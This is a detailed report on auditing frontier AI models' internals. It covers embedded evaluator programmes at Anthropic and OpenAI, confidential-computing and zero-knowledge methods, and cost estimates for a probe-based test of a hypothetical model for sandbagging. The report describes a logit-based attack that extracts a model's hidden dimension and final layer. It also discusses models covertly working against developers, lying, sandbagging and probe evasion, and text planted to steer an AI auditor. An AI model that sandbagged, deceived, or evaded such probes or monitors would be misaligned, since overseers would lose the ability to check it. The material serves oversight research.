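On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring outside evaluators into the company. In *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?*, Ough (2026) reports that the evaluators would get desks, access badges and the right to publish their main findings without Anthropic's editorial control. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the plan within hours and promised "employee-like access" at his own company.

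GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published nine days later, recommended continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The assessments would cover how a developer monitors its own AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models are aligned. Embedded assessments would suit an audit of internals mainly because evaluators can work with sensitive material on the developer's own secure systems.

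Anthropic has come closer to the promise by starting to give a METR team employee-like access, which it announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic has encouraged its employees to share information with the METR staff as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

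Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. A strict reading of the architecture exclusion might prevent METR from working with raw activations at all, because the number of values in a layer's activations reveals how wide that layer is.

The hardest point to settle had been what evaluators could publish. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over this because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Evaluators objected that the same information can be essential to judging a risk. Anthropic then gave up any veto over METR's findings. It can still require narrowly defined redactions, but METR may dispute them publicly without revealing what was removed.

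Anthropic is creating three tiers of rights for outside reviewers, and only METR is in the top one. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August Risk Report, is in the lowest tier and needs approval to publish, although Anthropic says it will consider expanding those rights after the review.

The business ties between Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, raise the question of Accenture's independence. Anthropic pays for its assessment work, and the two already had a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess. Anthropic's criteria say that evaluators should not depend financially on the company. Anthropic has acknowledged that standards for funding are unsettled, and has discussed pilots in which non-profits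 would use their own money.

### Embedded assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November. Depending on what each assessment needs, they receive access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use" (quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

| Assessor | Task | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
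| Goodfire | Analysing model internals to monitor and debug training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward), and a likely second test of its monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception | Six weeks from early December; no publication about internal-only models |

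Only Goodfire's task is explicitly about interpretability, and it is the least like an audit. Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the task looks much like contract work for OpenAI in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He also cites a report that Goodfire turned down a possible purchase by OpenAI for more than $5 billion, which suggests Goodfire values its independence.

The other arrangements give assessors information more than access to the model. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* lists code, datasets, training results with the model's reasoning, and the ability to query checkpoints. The queries are black-box access under Charnock and colleagues' classification. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes access to a handful of models and their raw chains of thought. Evidently, an assessor can be embedded at a developer without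 an agreed right to run a probe.

Transluce says its pilot is not comparable to "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, makes a similar complaint in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She objects to the narrow scopes, the lists of approved employees and the lack of access to staff messages on Slack. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the voluntary programme but agrees that it falls short of Altman's pledge.

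Contact with employees was already contentious. In October OpenAI fired three people who had worked on safety. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI fired them for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a reprint of a CNBC report. OpenAI says the three broke its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information, and disputes Balesni's claim that staff are now afraid to talk to outsiders. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He now calls Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" and says the company wants to abandon it quietly.

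Under the publication terms, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) treats this right to explain the limits of Apollo's work as essential.

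Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI granted or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Any auditor of a model's internals should do the same. An auditor who asks for activations may well be refused, but the published results would then report the refusal.

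## Protecting trade secrets and weights during an audit

A developer that refuses to show an auditor its model's activations may have real secrets to protect. The weights are the most valuable, but a developer may also want to hide the architecture, such as the width of the model's layers, and the training methods that give it an advantage over competitors. Charnock and colleagues add that developers may want to hide weaknesses in their safeguards, since an auditor who tests a safety classifier learns how to get past it. They also worry that auditors who work for several developers could accidentally carry know-how from one to another.

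The auditor also has secrets to protect. If the developer sees the test questions, they may end up in its training data, on purpose or by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of 31 models. Some questions are also dangerous in themselves. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) notes that a test of a model's knowledge of biological weapons may have to contain some of that knowledge. An auditor who examines a model's internals also needs to hide the search method, because a developer that knew which direction a probe reads could train the model to evade the probe.

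### Why internals leak more than outputs

Even a model's outputs can give away part of its design, as Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, showed. In its last step, a language model multiplies a list of h activations by a matrix of weights, W, to get a raw score (logit) for every token in its vocabulary:

logits = W · g(p)

where p is the prompt and g(p) is the final list of activations. The vocabulary is usually much larger than h, which researchers call the hidden dimension. The smallest LLaMA model, for example, has an h of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000.

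Suppose instead that h is 2 and the vocabulary has three tokens. Each set of logits is then a point in three-dimensional space, but all of them lie on one plane. After two independent outputs, every new one is a weighted sum of those two, which tells an outsider that h is 2. With a real model, the attacker sends thousands of random prompts and counts the independent outputs. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model whose hidden dimension is 2,048, the attack gave 2,047. The attacker can also recover W from the same outputs, apart from an unknown change of coordinates.

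Carlini and colleagues extracted the whole last layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20. They also found the hidden dimension of the larger gpt-3.5-turbo for less than $200, and estimated that extracting its last layer would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI's interface returned probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, but it let users raise the scores of tokens they chose, so the researchers could raise each token's score in turn until the interface returned its probability. OpenAI and Google have since changed their interfaces to make the attack harder.

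An auditor with access to activations would not need this attack to find the hidden dimension, h, because it is the number of activations listed for each token at a layer. Activations also contain far more information than outputs. A token chosen from 32,000 possibilities carries about 15 bits, whereas 4,096 activations stored at 16 bits each take up 65,536 bits for one token at one layer. If the auditor sees the inputs and outputs of a part of the model that only multiplies by a matrix, h linearly independent examples are enough to solve for the matrix.

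Parts of a model with non-linear steps are harder to copy. Carlini and colleagues cite work from 2019 in which an attacker who had the gradients of a small two-layer network could reproduce it almost exactly, but they note that such attacks don't scale to production language models. For now, a rival could probably use activations to work out a model's design more easily than to copy the whole model, though activations could also help it train an imitation.

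### Contracts, secure rooms and restricted interfaces

The simplest protection is a contract that limits what auditors may take away and penalises them for leaks. Brundage and colleagues describe "clean teams", people who are allowed to see confidential information but have no part in their organisation's competitive decisions. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) recommends training auditors to handle secrets, and warns that confidentiality terms should not weaken whistleblower protections. A contract works if the auditor is competent and honest and a court could repair the damage from a leak, but a court cannot recover weights that someone has already copied.

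The developer can also have auditors work in a secure room on its premises. The weights stay in the building, and the developer can escort visitors, give them accounts that expire and log every file they open. In early 2025 Tlaie and Farrell preferred on-site access to any remote arrangement but thought it unfeasible then, partly because states might treat foreign evaluators as spies. METR's staff now work inside Anthropic, so it is feasible at least when the developer is willing and has chosen the evaluator. But a secure room protects the developer better than the auditor, because the auditor runs its queries on computers the developer controls.

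A restricted interface can provide what Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access. The auditor can work from anywhere and receives only the values that the interface returns. The interface is secure only if permitted answers cannot be combined to work out information it is meant to withhold, and the attack on OpenAI's interface showed that they can be combined in this way.

Probes could leak in the same way. Suppose the interface runs any probe the auditor sends and returns only its raw score, which is a weighted sum of the activations. If there are 4,096 activations, each score gives the auditor one equation with 4,096 unknowns, so 4,096 different probes on the same input would recover every activation. The developer can limit the leak by returning only a yes or no and by capping the number of probes per input. The auditor has to trust that the developer isn't recording the questions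 or answering them with a different model.

### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, runs the audit on hardware whose operator cannot see or alter the data inside. According to Trask and colleagues, the manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip and publishes a certificate that lets anyone recognise the chip's signature. While the enclave runs, the chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a temporary key. As the software loads, the chip also computes a hash of it, a short string that changes if the software changes. The chip then signs the hash, producing a report called an attestation. The developer and the auditor each compare the hash with that of the code they approved, and send in the weights and the questions only if the hashes match.

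An enclave protects both sides as long as nobody has extracted the chip's secrets and the manufacturer does not collude with whoever operates the computer. The approved code also has to be safe, because the enclave would run a program that sends the weights to the auditor. The auditor can't always read all of the developer's code, since some of it may be a trade secret. Trask and colleagues therefore let each side black out parts of its code, while a tool checks that the hidden parts use only operations from an agreed list, none of which can send data out. Harack thinks enclaves are probably good enough for commercial models but not for state secrets, because their designers did not aim to keep out great powers.

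Model size used to be a serious limit on confidential computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) reported that confidential computing on NVIDIA's H100 chips worked only on a single GPU (the type of processor that runs most AI models). *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) also reported no support for multiple GPUs. One H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, too little for a model with hundreds of billions of weights.

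That limit no longer holds, since NVIDIA now supports up to eight B200s or B300s. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes already listed a mode for eight GPUs of the H100's generation, but the newer B200s could still run only one at a time (NVIDIA, 2025).

| Hardware | GPUs protected together | Encrypted traffic between GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| H100, original mode | 1 | Not needed |
| H100 and H200, Protected PCIe mode | 8 | No |
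| B200, August 2025 | 1 | Not needed |
| B200 and B300, 2026 | Up to 8 | Yes |

NVIDIA's Protected PCIe mode leaves traffic between GPUs unencrypted to improve performance, which might expose data to someone who could tap the connections inside the machine. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises protection for a whole rack of its latest chips, the Vera Rubin generation.

Eight B200s have about 1,460 gigabytes of usable memory in total, which is enough for a trillion weights stored at 8 bits each, but not at 16. A model that doesn't fit in this memory needs several machines. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) explains that the confidential mode blocks direct transfers between GPUs in different machines, so the data must take a slower route.

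A model can run in an enclave with little loss of speed. On up to eight B200s, Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of about 1 to 3 per cent when models answered prompts and 10 to 13 per cent in training. Software not adapted to the confidential mode lost 30 to 40 per cent. Asad and Grunseid work for a vendor, Confidential.ai, and did not test the enclave's security. On a single H100, *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports delays of 21 to 30 per cent on two open models.

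An audit of internals may be at the slow end of this range. Each instruction sent to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode, and well-tuned software avoids most of this delay by bundling instructions. In a synthetic test by Asad and Grunseid, the confidential run took 1.04 times as long as the ordinary one with bundling and 2.4 times as long without it. Interpretability code often interrupts the forward pass to read or change activations, which makes bundling harder. Even the slower speed would be tolerable for a test of a few hundred questions, though.

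### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone did a computation correctly without revealing its secret inputs. The developer publishes a commitment, which fixes the weights without disclosing them. The developer then runs the model and proves that those weights produced the answer. The auditor can check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting a chip manufacturer. But the developer normally runs the test, so it sees the questions. The proof also does not show that the questions were good.

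These proofs are faster than their reputation suggests. *DiFR* (2025) reports that a system called zkLLM needed 803 seconds to prove one forward pass of a model with 13 billion parameters (roughly, weights). It also repeats an estimate of 18 days for an answer of 2,000 tokens, which assumes a separate proof for each token. *Sable* (2026) puts zkLLM's proving time at 30.2 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per parameter and token, which implies that the 803 seconds covered about 2,000 tokens at once. An auditor checking a finished answer of that length would therefore wait about 13 minutes.

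Newer systems are faster still. *Sable* reports 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds on a 32-billion-parameter model, partly because of a faster GPU, but its method does not yet hide the weights. It cites 0.56 picoseconds for FlashProve, a system that does hide them, counting only the parameters the model uses for each token. If Model M used 100 billion parameters per token and each of its 200 questions and answers came to 500 tokens, one run at that rate would take

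0.56 × 10⁻¹² × 10¹¹ × 100,000 = 5,600 seconds,

or about an hour and a half. This is an extrapolation, and the commitment takes extra time. Measurements in *zkLLMPoT* (2026) suggest 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, so a trillion-parameter model would need around 34 to 39 hours, once for each version.

Proof systems differ in speed and in how much they reveal about the model. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), proofs for versions of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, took between 104 and 526 seconds for 16 tokens on ordinary processors. A proof's size can also reveal something about the model's architecture, which *NanoZK* (2026) avoids by keeping each proof below 4 kilobytes whatever the model's width. The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) takes milliseconds, but it shows the checker a sample of the weights and activations, so it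 doesn't suit a developer who wants to keep them secret.

All these timings are for ordinary forward passes. A probe would add little arithmetic, but someone would have to build it into the proof. Tlaie and Farrell judged another technique, homomorphic encryption, which computes directly on encrypted data, to be far from ready for modern language models. Enclaves are therefore more practical for auditing internals today.

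### Auditing Model M without seeing its weights

Schnabl and colleagues designed a protocol for running secret tests on a secret model and tried it with Llama-3.1-8B. They used it for behavioural benchmarks, but the test specified for Model M would fit into it:

1. **Fix the model.** The developer publishes a hash of M's weights, system prompt and tools before the audit. Nobody can work out the weights from this fingerprint, but the developer can't swap in a better-behaved model later without changing it.
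2. **Agree on the code.** Both sides approve a program that contains the method for finding the direction, the controls and the threshold. The enclave attests that it is running this program. The developer then sends in the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends in the encrypted questions.
3. **Run the test.** The program finds the direction associated with deliberate failure. It asks the questions normally, then with that direction suppressed, then with random directions suppressed. The activations never leave the enclave.
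4. **Release the score.** For each subject, the enclave releases the number of answers that changed from wrong to right, the number that changed from right to wrong, and the number of refusals. It signs a record that ties these results to the hashes of the model and the test.
5. **Check the deployed model.** The servers that customers use also run in enclaves. Each one compares its model's hash with the audited one and shuts down if they differ.

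A count between 0 and 100 carries less than seven bits. If M has 100 billion weights stored at 16 bits each, they take up 1.6 trillion bits, so even malicious code could not leak them through a few counts. The code could still leak a smaller secret, such as the number of layers, and repeated runs would leak more. The two sides should therefore agree on the number of runs in advance.

The last step is the most demanding because the developer has to run its whole product in enclaves, not just the audit. If the developer doesn't do this, Scher and Thiergart suggest repeating the evaluation on the public version and comparing the results. This should reveal a crude substitution but might miss a small change.

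Developers often compress a model before deployment, which changes its hash. The protocol lets an enclave certify that one model is a compressed version of another, but the two may still behave differently. In Schnabl and colleagues' experiment, a compressed Llama scored 51.4 per cent on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9 per cent for the original, partly because the context sizes differed. The 7.5-point gap is three quarters of the 10-point threshold for Model M, so the auditor should test the version that customers will get.

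The prototype was expensive because it ran on ordinary processors. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on an unprotected GPU. Newer confidential GPUs should remove most of that difference.

### Pilots with real evaluators

In 2024 the UK AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute), Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined tested an enclave. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes the trial as a rehearsal. The model was GPT-2 and the questions came from a public biology dataset, so neither side had a real secret at stake. The evaluation took less than two hours, and Anthropic could read the institute's code but not its questions. Harack concludes that this approach could work at scale today, while Beers and Toner expect the largest models to need significant engineering work. The more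 cautious view seems safer, since the trial used five rows of data, according to Trask and colleagues.

In November 2026, Trask and colleagues reported a pilot that involved real secrets. Google DeepMind put Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary model, into an enclave on an H100 GPU in Google's cloud. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute tested it with unpublished questions from MLCommons, an organisation that produces AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI safety institute tested it with its own private questions about harmful content. Trask and colleagues, many of whom work for Google or the evaluators, believe this was the first time an enclave had protected both a proprietary frontier-class model and another organisation's closed benchmark.

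The protection was incomplete. Rewriting the model's software with only open-source components would have taken too much work, so AVERI accepted some code that it could not inspect. Google owned both the model and the cloud, and the evaluators relied on its services to verify the attestation, so they still had to trust Google to some extent not to look at their questions. Trask and colleagues say that computing power is no longer the main bottleneck, and that legal agreements and code review take more effort.

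Both pilots tested only the models' outputs. Running a probe in the same enclave should be technically possible, but only if the auditor already knows which probe to run.

### When the auditor does not know what to look for

Much interpretability research is exploratory. An auditor might find a strange feature with a sparse autoencoder, steer it to see what happens and then look for the training data that produced it. An enclave runs only code that both sides have approved, and the auditor can't submit all the code at the start because later steps depend on earlier results. If each approval took a day, a search with 50 steps would take 50 working days, while the Code of Practice suggests that 20 are enough for most evaluations.

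Scher and Thiergart recognise this problem and suggest that inspectors who need access to internals could work in a data centre that both sides trust. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) proposes putting an AI auditor inside the enclave, where it can examine private material freely but give only yes-or-no answers to people outside. A hundred answers reveal at most 100 bits. The developer could plant text that instructs the AI auditor to answer yes, although a signed transcript would record this. The proposal is for auditing code. An AI that audited activations would also need to be good at interpretability.

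A more practical approach is for the auditor to explore the model on the developer's premises, then confirm the finding in an enclave. After learning which feature matters, the auditor can write a fixed test and run it in the enclave on fresh questions. Outsiders would then have a result that did not depend on the developer's computers, though they would still have to trust the developer about anything the auditor could not turn into a test.

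The finding may also have to stay secret. If an auditor discovers a phrase that makes a model write insecure code, publishing the phrase would give everyone a working attack. A direction that controls refusals would be useful to anyone who stole the weights, and an explanation of where a feature came from could expose the training data. Reporting only a score avoids these risks but gives the developer little help in deciding what to fix. In Trask and colleagues' system the two sides choose who receives the result, so the developer could get the phrase while the public learns only that it exists and how often it works. The auditor would also need the right to say publicly if the developer failed to fix the problem.

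## Compute, staff and money an audit of internals needs

An auditor with permission to examine a model, and a secure place to do it, still has to pay for computers, tools and people who can interpret the results. Most published cost figures come from work on small or open models, so any figure for a frontier model is an extrapolation. But costs clearly differ widely between methods, from a probe, which is cheap to train, to a set of sparse autoencoders covering a whole model, which is a large engineering project.

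### What each part of the work costs

A forward pass takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so running a few hundred test questions takes little compute even on a very large model. Training a sparse autoencoder takes far more because it learns from the activations of billions of tokens.

Those activations take up a lot of space. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, describe how they trained autoencoders for Google's open Gemma 2 models. The 9-billion-parameter version has 3,584 activations per token at the end of each layer. The researchers stored each one in 4 bytes, so 8 billion tokens came to

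8 × 10⁹ × 3,584 × 4 ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes,

or about 115 terabytes for one point in one layer. The whole project filled about 22,500 terabytes. They calculated that keeping activations for 10 to 100 days typically cost at least ten times less than running the model again.

Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope project produced more than 400 autoencoders with over 30 million features. It used over 20 per cent of the compute that went into training GPT-3, which Google DeepMind (2024) put at about 15 per cent of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B. For the later Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports about 110,000 terabytes of stored data and over a trillion trained parameters. A single autoencoder for a small model takes much less compute. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports about 24 hours on one A100, an older GPU.

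Circuit diagrams need tools that span many layers. Anthropic's researchers estimated that training such a tool would take about 210 hours on one H100 for Gemma 2 2B and about 3,844 hours for Gemma 2 9B. The second figure is 18 times the first for a model 4.5 times the size, because the larger tool also has more features and learns from more text. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain in Google's *Gemma Scope 2* technical paper that, in a naive implementation, the computation grows with the square of the number of layers. Skipping inactive features makes that growth roughly linear, but the number of parameters still grows with the square. They trained tools that span every layer only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

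Probes need labelled examples, and there seems to be no published price for these. Labels cost almost nothing when the auditor creates the property being labelled, for example by telling a model to lie, but they cost more when a biologist has to judge whether an answer about virology is correct.

Interpreting the results also takes staff time. In 2025 Anthropic said that a person needed a few hours to understand a circuit, even for prompts of tens of words. At three hours each, Model M's 200 test questions would take one person 15 weeks of full-time work, and each circuit diagram would typically explain only one token of an answer.

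### What more access, data and computing buy

An auditor with limited resources has to choose what to ask for. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measures how much access, data and compute each improve an audit and whether one can replace another.

They chose three tasks with known answers:

| | Fairness | Manipulation | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Question** | How far apart are a model's average predictions for two groups? | Did the developer report the model's response to this input or to another one? | Is the model's reply a lie? |
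| **Models** | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B, Qwen 72B |
| **Queries** | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each model | Between 100 and 3,000 for each model |
| **Probe size** | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 parameters | 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |

For each task, they trained probes at every combination of access, queries and probe size. The lowest level of access was the output alone. Higher levels added output scores or probabilities, then hidden layers, working back from the output towards the input. For lies, they ran each of the 280 combinations 64 times. They drew curves through combinations that performed equally well, like contours on a map. If many queries with little access fall on the same curve as few queries with more access, the auditor can trade one for the other. If the curves run parallel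 to a resource's axis, more of that resource does not help.

"Compute" here means the size of the probe, not the computation needed to run the model. The curves somewhat overstate performance, because they show whichever of the 64 runs did best on the test data.

For fairness, more access reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. Larger probes reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. This makes sense because a fairness gap is a difference between average outputs, which the auditor can already see. With four queries, two per group, a simple estimate of the gap between yes-or-no predictions can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, and more queries improve that estimate much more than looking inside the model does.

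Suppose a lender's model would reject an applicant, but the developer manipulates the audit by reporting the model's response to a similar applicant whom it would accept. "Accept" is a plausible answer, so the output alone doesn't reveal the substitution. Goyal and colleagues measured how well a probe detects such manipulation by the chance that it scores a random manipulated response above a random honest one, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Probes given only the prediction scored about 0.50, however many queries or parameters they had.

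The raw score added 0.08 on average, the hidden layer nearest the output 0.06, the layer nearest the input 0.05 and the middle layer almost nothing. The layer nearest the input helps because it still carries details of the applicant the model processed, and these don't match the applicant in the query. Access was decisive, but the average was still only about 0.69. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, and larger probes seldom helped. A developer could also try to forge the activations, although Goyal and colleagues think this would be harder than changing an output. An enclave or a zero-knowledge proof would address the problem more directly by tying each answer to its input.

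To test whether a probe could detect lies, the researchers used transcripts in which the system prompt told a model either to answer truthfully or to deceive, and hid that prompt from the probe. The hidden layer nearest the output raised the probe's score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Going from 100 transcripts to 3,000 added about 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them. The probe scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layer, slightly below the 0.92 it scored with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. With 3,000 transcripts and a hidden layer, it scored 0.98. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 when there were 3,000 transcripts.

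Probes using only the text scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, and on Mistral more transcripts could make up for missing hidden layers. Because the models differed this much, a rule based on tests of one might require too much or too little access to another.

With full access and all the data, average performance fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training to 0.67 on other kinds, such as denying knowledge to a user who states a harmful purpose. When models under similar pressure chose an answer they would not normally give, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. On these unfamiliar lies, performance peaked when the probe saw only text and output probabilities, then fell as it gained hidden layers. The probe had probably learnt details in the hidden layers that go with an instruction to lie rather than with lying in general. Adding transcripts of the same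 kind beyond about 560 also made the average slightly worse.

An auditor of Model M could face the same problem, because M's direction comes from examples in which someone told the model to fail. The auditor would probably learn more from 600 examples of each of five kinds of underperformance than from 3,000 of one kind. This inference comes from a study of lies and has not been tested on sandbagging.

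Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules should specify access, data and compute together. Their results suggest that a developer who refuses to share activations could reasonably offer more queries instead in a fairness audit, but not in an audit of manipulation.

### A budget for Model M

The budget below compares two audits. The first runs only the test specified for Model M. The second also trains sparse autoencoders to look for forms of sandbagging that nobody specified.

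| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Model M | 100 billion parameters, 100 layers, 10,000 activations per token at each layer | Assumed |
| One H100 GPU | $3 an hour, 2 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second | Assumed |
| Staff | $150 an hour, including overheads | Assumed |
| Test | Three people for 20 business days, with eight GPUs rented throughout | Days from the Code of Practice, the rest assumed |
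| New questions | 100, at three hours each | Number from M's specification, hours assumed |
| Examples for finding the direction | 3,000, with 300 checked by hand at five minutes each | Number from Goyal and colleagues, checking assumed |
| Sparse autoencoders | 30, covering 10 layers at three settings, with a million features each | Assumed |
| Training text | 8 billion tokens, run through M five times | Tokens from Gemma Scope, repeats assumed |
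| Engineering | Three people for 12 weeks | Assumed |
| Reading features | 500 by experts at one hour each, 100,000 by a language model at 5 cents each | Assumed |

The test would take less than six hours at the speed of one GPU, even with 20 million tokens for controls and repeats. But M would not fit on one GPU, and researchers need it available while they work, so most of the rental cost would be for time when the GPUs are idle.

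Each autoencoder would have 20 billion parameters, because it needs one set of weights to encode 10,000 activations as a million features and another to rebuild them. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so 30 autoencoders would need

30 × 6 × (2 × 10¹⁰) × (8 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.9 × 10²² operations,

or about 40,000 GPU-hours.

| Cost | Probe-only audit | Audit with new tools |
|---|---|---|
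| Writing questions and checking examples | $49,000 | $49,000 |
| Running and analysing the test | $72,000 | $72,000 |
| GPUs for the test | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| Running M to obtain training activations | – | $33,000 |
| Training the autoencoders | – | $120,000 |
| Engineers | – | $216,000 |
| Labelling features by machine | – | $5,000 |
| Experts reading features | – | $75,000 |
| **Total** | **$137,000** | **$586,000** |

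People account for 88 per cent of the smaller budget and 70 per cent of the larger one. Both budgets leave out legal work, secure premises and the time of the developer's own staff. That staff time could be substantial. Maurice Chiodo told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to auditors as none, and that auditors primarily need access to people.

The larger budget includes no long-term storage. Keeping activations from ten layers would take 3,200 terabytes, or $64,000 a month at an assumed $20 per terabyte, whereas another run through M would cost about $6,700. For Gemma Scope, storing activations was cheaper than recomputing them, presumably because Google can store data more cheaply than an auditor can rent space.

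The probe-only audit is the better choice for the narrow claim about Model M, because the extra $449,000 buys only a chance of finding something unexpected. It would make more sense for the developer to train such tools once and lend them to several auditors, who could spend their money on checking the tools.

### What the auditor must repeat after an update

If the developer changes only the system prompt or tools, the auditor has to rerun the test but can keep the probes and autoencoders. A change to the weights makes the stored activations outdated, and the auditor then has to find the direction again and test it on new copies of M with planted sandbagging. The old probes would not work on a new model with a different number of activations per layer.

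An autoencoder can sometimes be adapted when its model is trained further. McDougall and colleagues took the autoencoders for the original Gemma 3 models and adjusted them for the chat versions using chat responses, which was quicker than training new ones. They cite earlier evidence that most features carry over. An auditor would want to know about the features that don't, and an adjusted autoencoder may be least reliable where the model has changed most.

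Suppose the questions have stayed secret and the code already works, so a repeat of the probe-only test takes three people and eight GPUs one week. It would cost about $22,000, and two repeats a year would be easy to afford. If a developer changed M every week, the test would have to be repeated 52 times a year, which would cost more than $1.1 million and occupy all three people full time.

### Who can do the work, and who pays them

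Staff at the companies that auditors would examine have much of the experience with these tools. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, who reproduced and extended work on circuit tracing, came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, Decode and EleutherAI. This is only one collaboration, but researchers outside the leading developers rarely get to practise on the largest models.

An audit team also needs people other than interpretability researchers. Chiodo argues that it must include a counterpart for every role on the development team, because auditors cannot audit a role they do not understand. Three people might be enough to test one claim about Model M, but by his standard they could not audit the whole company.

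Most ways of funding audits have drawbacks. Developers can easily afford half a million dollars, but an auditor who depends on their fees for income has a reason to please them. A non-profit that used its own money, as in the pilots Anthropic has discussed, would need substantial donations to pay for several audits like the larger one above. Research grants help develop methods (a grant from CSET supported Goyal and colleagues) but do not give auditors a steady income. A regulator could charge developers a fee and choose the auditors itself, so that developers would not choose the auditors they fund.

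Independent funding may not keep auditors impartial if they work inside a company for months. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that placing them alongside employees was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

Shared tools reduce the cost of training new auditors. Google's Gemma Scope autoencoders are free to download, and Anthropic has released a circuit-tracing library whose diagrams people can explore on Neuronpedia, a public website. Students can practise on open models without paying for a project the size of Gemma Scope. But an autoencoder works only with the model it was trained on, or a close relative, so these tools can't be used directly on Model M.

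Auditors also have to check tools made by others. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes tests of several public collections of autoencoders, including Qwen Scope, whose makers removed unusually large activations without specifying the cutoff. The researchers had to try three cutoffs to evaluate it. A developer that lends an auditor its autoencoders should therefore also provide the training settings.

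### Checking automated results

Labelling Gemma Scope's 30 million features by hand, at one minute each, would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 years of full-time work for one person. McDougall and colleagues used a language model to label features. It read passages where a feature was active and passages where it wasn't, and wrote an explanation. It then had to use that explanation to pick out the active passages from a mixed list. This is cheap to repeat, but a label that predicts when a feature is active may not describe how the feature affects the behaviour of the model being audited.

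People can estimate how often such labels are wrong by checking a random sample. If 10 per cent of the 100,000 labels in the Model M budget were wrong, a sample of 400 would give an estimate accurate to about 3 percentage points. At 15 minutes per label, the check would take 100 hours and cost $15,000. But it would not show which of the unchecked labels were wrong, so experts would still need to examine every feature that the audit's conclusion depended on.

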